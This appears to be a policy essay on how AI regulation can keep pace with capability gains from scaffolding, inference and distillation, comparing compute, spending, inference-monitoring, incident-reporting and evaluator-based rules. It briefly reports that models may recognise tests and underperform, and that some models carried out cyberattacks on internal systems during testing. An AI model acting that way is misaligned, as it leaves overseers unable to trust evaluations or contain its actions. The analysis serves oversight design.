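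Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

A model that recognises a test will not necessarily fail it on purpose, but the possibility makes a low score harder to trust, though a high score is still good evidence that the model has an ability. This is a problem for a law under which a low score would free a developer from its duties. A regulator could treat high scores as decisive and low scores as provisional, but it could then never fully clear a model.

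Anthropic's experience suggests that even high scores can be hard to interpret. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes the company's February announcement as saying that preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not yet give decisive answers. A company can take precautions when a result is ambiguous, but a regulator that did the same might have to defend the decision in court.

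### Rules about inference

Ord suggests one way to keep compute thresholds useful. A law would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if post-training had taught it to benefit from heavy inference. A lower threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-R1. According to Caparelli Piochi in *The Inference Gap*, that model took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU's and California's thresholds, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

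Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries, since someone would have to decide how much post-training is enough. Because so many leading models now reason before they answer, the second condition would exclude few of them, and in practice the rule would resemble a threshold of 10^24. Like any fixed threshold, it would apply to Heron once and give nobody a reason to reassess the model later.

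Ord thinks adding inference compute to the total would be worse. Compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but a total that included inference would depend on how people used the model. Heron would exceed the threshold when it worked on a problem for a week but not when it drafted an email.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Testing at a lower budget can be badly misleading, because a small model that reasons for a long time can outperform one 14 times larger at standard settings. Under this rule, a provider that later added capability by raising the maximum would have to test again.

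However, the limit applies to each call separately, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. The scaffold that improved Heron had several copies check one another's work, which could leave the budget for each call unchanged. The rule is also much weaker for open models, because their developers can only disclose a budget in the documentation and cannot control what users do.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what a regulator could do about inference with existing technology. It lists 20 mechanisms, which monitor use (such as counting the tokens in each request), verify it (such as cryptographically signing a model's tool calls), or restrict it (such as limiting a customer's rate of use or closing the account). For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially.

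That figure is less impressive once one asks whom the mechanisms would stop:

| Who is trying to get round the controls | Mechanisms Ansari rates as adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with a state's resources | 3 |
| A state that runs the model itself | 0 |

A state with its own chips can run the model without the controls. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards trained into a model, but adding a separate filter or closing the account still works if the provider runs the modified model. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

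Inference controls also intrude on more people than training rules do. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications, and finds that the law on such monitoring is much less developed than the technology. If a regulator looks for dangerous use by how much computation it takes, better algorithms will make that use harder to detect, just as they let capable models fall below a training threshold.

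### Rules based on the developer

A rule can also apply to a company and everything it builds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument for this approach, in which a company's annual spending on AI research or computation could trigger the rules. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has a spending trigger. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers organisations that spend at least $100 million a year and have put at least $5 million into one model.

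Accountants can measure spending, and the total doesn't depend on how a company divides its computation between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. A spending rule would cover Anthropic's models both above and below 10^26 FLOP. A later Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis explains that most duties under SB 53 apply only if the company's revenue and the model's training computation both exceed their thresholds. So a large company can avoid most of these duties by training efficiently.

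But a spending rule misses anyone who improves a model cheaply. The university group that wrote Heron's new scaffold might have spent only a few thousand dollars. A fixed amount of money also buys more capability each year. If costs fall by a factor of 3.6 to 8.5 a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost between about $1.4 million and $8 million in two years. At the faster rate, its developer would spend less than even Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model.

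Large companies also build many harmless models, so a rule that treated all their models alike would waste a lot of testing. Under the June proposal, rules about models and their uses would still have a role. A sensible division might be to use spending to decide which companies must keep retesting their models, and the test results to decide which models need protection.

### When duties begin

Duties that start at release come too late for models that a developer uses internally before then. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was already making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

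In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

Anthropic's August report covers Model 2 and describes a review that takes place before internal use. But the policy requires a report on an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic is best placed to judge that risk, but it also gains the most from using the model.

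SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring summaries of risks from internal use. It also requires a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified version of a frontier model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. An outsider's scaffold is not a release by the developer, so the improved Heron would not need a new report even if it were above the compute threshold.

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market covers testing. In October 2026, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* described the Commission's questions to both companies about how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations, so it evidently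 isn't convinced.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that has never left the laboratory. A security test is research in the ordinary sense, and developers might run fewer tests if each one created legal duties. The argument is weaker for a model already on sale, because the exemption covers only the time before a model reaches the market. It is also weak for a model that writes a company's software every day. A study by Pistillo, which Ansari cites, concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. A model that broke into a company's network would do the same damage whether or not it was on the market.

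California may go much further. Mowshowitz describes Senate Bill 27, which Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. It would limit the computation that developers use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. The wait would give testers time to examine the model before it helped build its successor. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects there to be very good objections to its main provisions. The obvious drawback is that it would slow useful research as well as dangerous research.

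Starting duties at the beginning of training would avoid disputes about release and internal use, but nobody can test the model at that point. Early duties therefore have to cover things like security, record-keeping and plans for later tests.

### Monitoring after release

Incident reports can reveal abilities that no tester thought to look for. New York requires them within 72 hours, while California and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's deadlines are 15 days and 24 hours, per the National Law Review.

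The main drawback is that somebody usually has to be harmed first. California's high threshold for a reportable incident also excludes many warnings, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A lower threshold would produce more reports than officials could investigate, and Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. They defend SB 53 largely as a way to collect evidence for later rules, which is a good reason to want reports of near misses, because these give the state information before anyone is hurt.

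CSIS also points out that the laws in New York and California place duties only on developers. If someone rents chips and runs a modified open model on them, the cloud company may be the only business able to notice. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on companies that supply computation, but it never became law.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models monitor their models' inputs and outputs and block risky enhancements, for example by limiting certain features. A developer that does this well needs a smaller safety buffer, because it can step in when somebody starts to improve the model in a dangerous direction.

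Embedded evaluators let outsiders see this work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

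This is a change from December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report without interference. An evaluator working inside the company can see a new technique while it is still being developed and ask for a retest before it reaches customers. But redactions can undo much of the benefit, as they did with METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. The arrangements are also voluntary, and they don't cover people outside the company who improve its models.

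### Published weights

A developer that finds a new danger in a closed model can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. It cannot do any of this for copies of published weights that other people have downloaded, so retesting those models serves mainly to warn defenders.

The safety buffer for an open model therefore has to last much longer. To last T years, a buffer must be a factor of g^T. For three years, that is 27 at threefold annual growth and 1,000 at tenfold. A developer could justify a smaller buffer if a stronger open model is likely to appear sooner, since the older one would then add little danger, or if defenders can fix the relevant weaknesses in the meantime.

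Ord argues that publishing a model's weights is less worrying if its best abilities depend on heavy inference, because whoever downloads them still has to pay for that computation. The expense matters for a criminal business that wants to run thousands of copies, but much less for a single attack, as the thousand-dollar exploits from GLM 5.3 show.

A strict buffer for open models would hurt independent researchers, who use published weights to study how models work, and small companies, which use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. If developers had to allow for a thousandfold gain, they could publish almost no models of current quality. A more modest rule would require developers to fine-tune a model with the best known methods before publishing it, because other people will certainly do the same afterward.

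### Computation as a first filter

Regulators still have to choose which models to examine first, and computation is a useful guide because developers can estimate it early and auditors can check it. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most computation. Most of this year's Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they still used a large amount of computation.

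Thoroughly testing only the models above a compute threshold can save a lot of money. If developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test costs $1 million, testing all of them would cost $1 billion, while testing only the 30 above the threshold would cost $30 million. Suppose two of the remaining 970 are dangerous. Running a crude automated test on those 970 at $5,000 each would add about $5 million, and if the test had an even chance of detecting each dangerous model, it would find one of the two on average. That second filter is good value, but because its elicitation is weak, a pass should not be treated as proof of safety.

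The compute filter itself needs updating as training methods change. Epoch AI's article compares GPT-4o, which scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, with o1, which scored 77%. The extra reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same amount of computation for more pre-training would have made almost no difference, so reasoning training improved performance far more per FLOP.

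Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, causes a similar problem. In an early example, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training computation. Most rules don't count the larger model's training computation toward the small model's total. Caparelli Piochi suggests requiring developers to disclose where a model's abilities came from.

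A layered system would use computation to pick out models at the start and other triggers to bring some of them back. Heron shows what each layer could add, assuming that its improvement came nine months after release:

| Layer | When it would notice the rise from 45 flaws to 70 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Never, though it would prompt the first tests | Records and estimates |
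| Retest every six months | At 12 months, if testers use the new scaffold | Repeated testing of old models |
| Inference monitoring | Perhaps at once, but only on the provider's servers | Users' privacy |
| Developer-based rule | Only if it includes a duty to retest | Work on harmless models |
| Embedded evaluators | When they hear of the scaffold | Access to company secrets |
| Incident reports | After somebody misuses Heron or it causes an accident | Harm that has already happened |

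Retesting will probably be a regulator's most expensive layer, because the number of old models keeps growing. If 30 new models a year cross the compute threshold and each stays in use for three years, retesting every model twice a year means about 180 tests a year. At $1 million each, that is six times the cost of the initial tests on each year's new models. Testers could avoid most of this cost by trying each new technique on the strongest few models of each generation and retesting the others only if those few improved a great deal.
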